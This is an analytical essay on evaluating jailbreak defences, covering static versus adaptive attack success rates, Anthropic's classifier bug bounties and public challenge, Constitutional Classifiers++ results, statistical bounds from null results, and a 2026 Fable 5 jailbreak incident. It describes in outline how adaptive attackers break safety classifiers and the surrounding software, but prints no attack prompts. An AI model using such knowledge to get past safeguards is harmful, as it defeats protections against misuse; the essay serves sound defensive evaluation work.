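Suppose a test set contains 25 types of attack in equal numbers. A defence always blocks 24 of them and never blocks the other. Its ASR is 4%, close to the 4.4% that Anthropic reported for its later classifiers. In general, if a share $w_k$ of the test prompts belongs to type k, and type k succeeds at rate $a_k$, the test measures

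$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{static}}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

The tester sets the weights, but an attacker who can tell success from failure will soon use only the type that works, so the rate that matters is the largest $a_k$, which here is 100%. Somebody trying the types in random order would find that type after 13 attempts on average. An adaptive attacker can also turn an attack that almost works into one that isn't in the test set, and no choice of weights can account for that.

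A 4% average could also come from 25 attack types that each succeed 4% of the time. An attacker would then gain nothing by concentrating on one type, although 17 independent tries would still give a 50% chance of at least one success. The two defences have the same average ASR, so readers can only tell them apart if the ASR is reported for each type.

### What adaptive evaluations have found

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human and automated attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also concludes that defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to the specific system.

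The 2026 paper retested several published defences with an adversary that knew which defence it faced. It presents the results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction of the original papers. That seems right, because a defence's published score can be accurate for the attacks it was tested on and still be a poor predictor of how it will do against others. Twelve broken defences don't prove that another will break, but they are a good reason not to rely on its score against a fixed set of attacks.

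### Paid attackers against the first prototype

Anthropic gave participants in its bug bounty two months to break its prototype classifiers. It invited 405 people from 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total.

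The participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. This gave them far more help than an attacker limited to a fixed prompt would have.

The researchers estimated the effort from activity logs, which they calibrated against participants' self-reported hours. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

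None of the 113 reports had all ten questions answered with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Nine had more than six answered at that level. At full detail, no report had more than five answered, and the best participant's reports combined had six.

Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. A held-out test of the classifier would not have found this error, because the classifier had worked, but people attacking a live system also test the software around the classifier.

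The null result is seriously limited because the system that withstood these participants was very strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A usable system might not have withstood them. Stronger attacks may also have gone unseen, because the payment rule gave participants little reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail.

Sharma and colleagues later built a version for the same subjects that refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They ran a sample of the bounty's prompts against it, and even fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the researchers point out that nobody had written those prompts to attack the new version. The replay was therefore a static test, even though the prompts came from adaptive attacks on the prototype.

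### The public challenge

The week-long public demonstration in February 2025 used a system built by the same method and ended with one universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's announcement, participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight questions, all of them in the last two days.

The announcement includes both a held-out style result, with over 95% of generated attacks blocked, and a universal jailbreak found within a week. These results are compatible because an attacker needs only one reliable attack, and one attack barely changes an average over 10,000 prompts.

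The counts alone, one universal jailbreak in the challenge and none in the bounty, don't show that either system was stronger. At the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the bounty's 4,720 hours would still produce none about 28% of the time. This is only a rough check, because it treats everybody's hours as interchangeable and ignores the differences in questions and systems.

Anthropic argues that attackers had an easier task in the challenge than they would in real life. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody pursuing a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason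 to report a success.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further red teaming exposed weaknesses in the first design that the earlier held-out evaluation had missed, and Anthropic replaced that design. Cunningham and colleagues used paid attackers to test four systems in turn. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

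| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Rate per 100,000 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| A cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The production system screens all traffic with a probe on the model's activations. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

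The last column gives a better comparison of refusals than the 0.38 points reported for the 2025 classifiers. Measured alongside the others, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic and the production system 0.050%, so the change of architecture alone can't explain most of the apparent fall from 0.38.

The evidence that reading input and output together helps is suggestive. If the first two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because one person's successive queries are not independent. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

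Only some high-risk vulnerabilities are universal jailbreaks. In the older design, four of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities got all eight questions answered at half detail, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. In the exchange classifier, one of the two high-risk vulnerabilities did so, and it took 100 hours.

In 569,000 queries to the third system, no bounty participant found a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty had not shown that the system could withstand other attackers.

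Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the production system, which faced about 1,736 hours of attack but only about a third as many queries as the third system. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Dividing the total hours by the number of successes gives about 1,736 hours per success, but that average includes the time of everyone who failed, and a defender has more reason to worry about the quickest attacker than the average one.

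### What a null result proves

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random variants on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. We can use the earlier formula for untested attack families to work out how much this rules out. If a share p of all valid variants were universal, n random draws would miss them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n.

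For n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's rules allow more than 10⁸ variants, and 0.3% of 10⁸ would be about 300,000 working attacks.

The calculation gives only an upper limit of 300,000, and the true number could be zero. If there were 300,000, many would be near-copies of one another, but an attacker needs only one. Sampling can't reduce the limit to zero. If the space contained a single universal jailbreak, a tester would have to run 95 million of the 100 million variants to have a 95% chance of finding it.

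The limit also applies only to successes the graders would have recognised. If they miss successes as often on these models as they did on weaker ones, only a near-perfect variant would qualify, so the null result doesn't rule out a larger number of variants that work on 80% or 90% of requests.

The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses variants well, because it assumes random draws. The 500 expert variants failed too, so the same formula gives a limit of about 0.6% for variants that this red teamer would pick. That limit doesn't cover another expert, or one who could revise each variant after a refusal, because they would pick from a different set of variants.

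The same reasoning applies to hours. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is still compatible with a rate of about one every 580 hours. Ten people of similar skill, working full time, would work that many hours in about a week and a half.

### Putting a price on an attack

Timm and colleagues use their null result to estimate what a successful attack would cost. They imagine an attacker who draws variants at random, tests each on eight requests, and tests any that pass on about a hundred more. The expected cost is roughly the cost of testing one variant multiplied by the number tried before one works. If at most 0.3% of variants work, that number is at least 333 on average. For models with no observed success, they report with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,200.

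That wording is too strong, partly because the calculation bounds an average. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one that did.

The $14,200 figure also appears to be a common cap rather than a cost calculated for each model. Query prices and screening both enter the formula, yet the figure is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also doesn't change when the attacker skips the eight-request screen, although skipping it raises the estimated cost on Grok 4.5's other domains from $102–206 to $719–954.

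The most important limit is that the bound assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, uses only its 67 primitives, and never rewrites an attack in response to a model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but those methods are the most likely to make progress where static attacks stall. The bound is therefore least informative for the models on which static attacks stalled. An adaptive attacker might spend more than $14,200 or much less.

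The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to break a system's safeguards. Davies reports that for some models, this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, and that his team eventually broke every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes improving safeguards but states that every tested system remains vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time taken can distinguish a good defence from a bad one even if every system is eventually broken, which a pass-or-fail result can't do. Any reported time needs a description of the attackers and the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse, for example, but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

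Industry is also moving towards recording how much effort a jailbreak takes. The Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft gives separate scores for how easy a jailbreak is to discover and deploy and for how much capability it unlocks. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until it has considered comments.

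### Why static tests remain useful

A tester can run a fixed set of attacks overnight, repeat it after every change, and send the same prompts to every model. A bounty takes months, and its participants improve as they go, so nobody can rerun it with the same people knowing only what they knew at the start. If two systems perform differently in two bounties, the reason may be a difference between the attackers rather than between the systems.

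Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of test. To choose a design for their probe, they ran each candidate on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. The best design let through about 1.4%. Holding out people as well as primitives is sensible because each attacker has habits. Running a new bounty for every candidate would have been impractical, but saved exchanges can't show how attackers would adapt to the new probe, so the researchers then had live attackers test the finished system.

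Failing a static test is also stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that fails is open to attacks that anyone with similar tools could easily find. Timm and colleagues therefore treat their test as a minimum standard and say that passing it does not guarantee that a model is secure.

| Question | Test that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the latest change weaken the defence against known attacks? | A fixed set, run before and after |
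| Which of two models better resists the same attacks? | A fixed set, run on both |
| Does the defence's training carry over to new techniques? | A held-out split with a stated rule |
| How much work does it take to get past the defence? | Adaptive attackers, with their skill, tools and hours recorded |
| Does the whole service hold up, including the software around the classifiers? | Adaptive attackers on the live system |

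Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the company, two governments' testers and private organisations attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. This prompted a US government order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model for about two weeks. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that it suspected no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

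Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show how long the same researchers would need to find another. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, a filter retrained on known attacks let through far more of the altered versions than of the originals.
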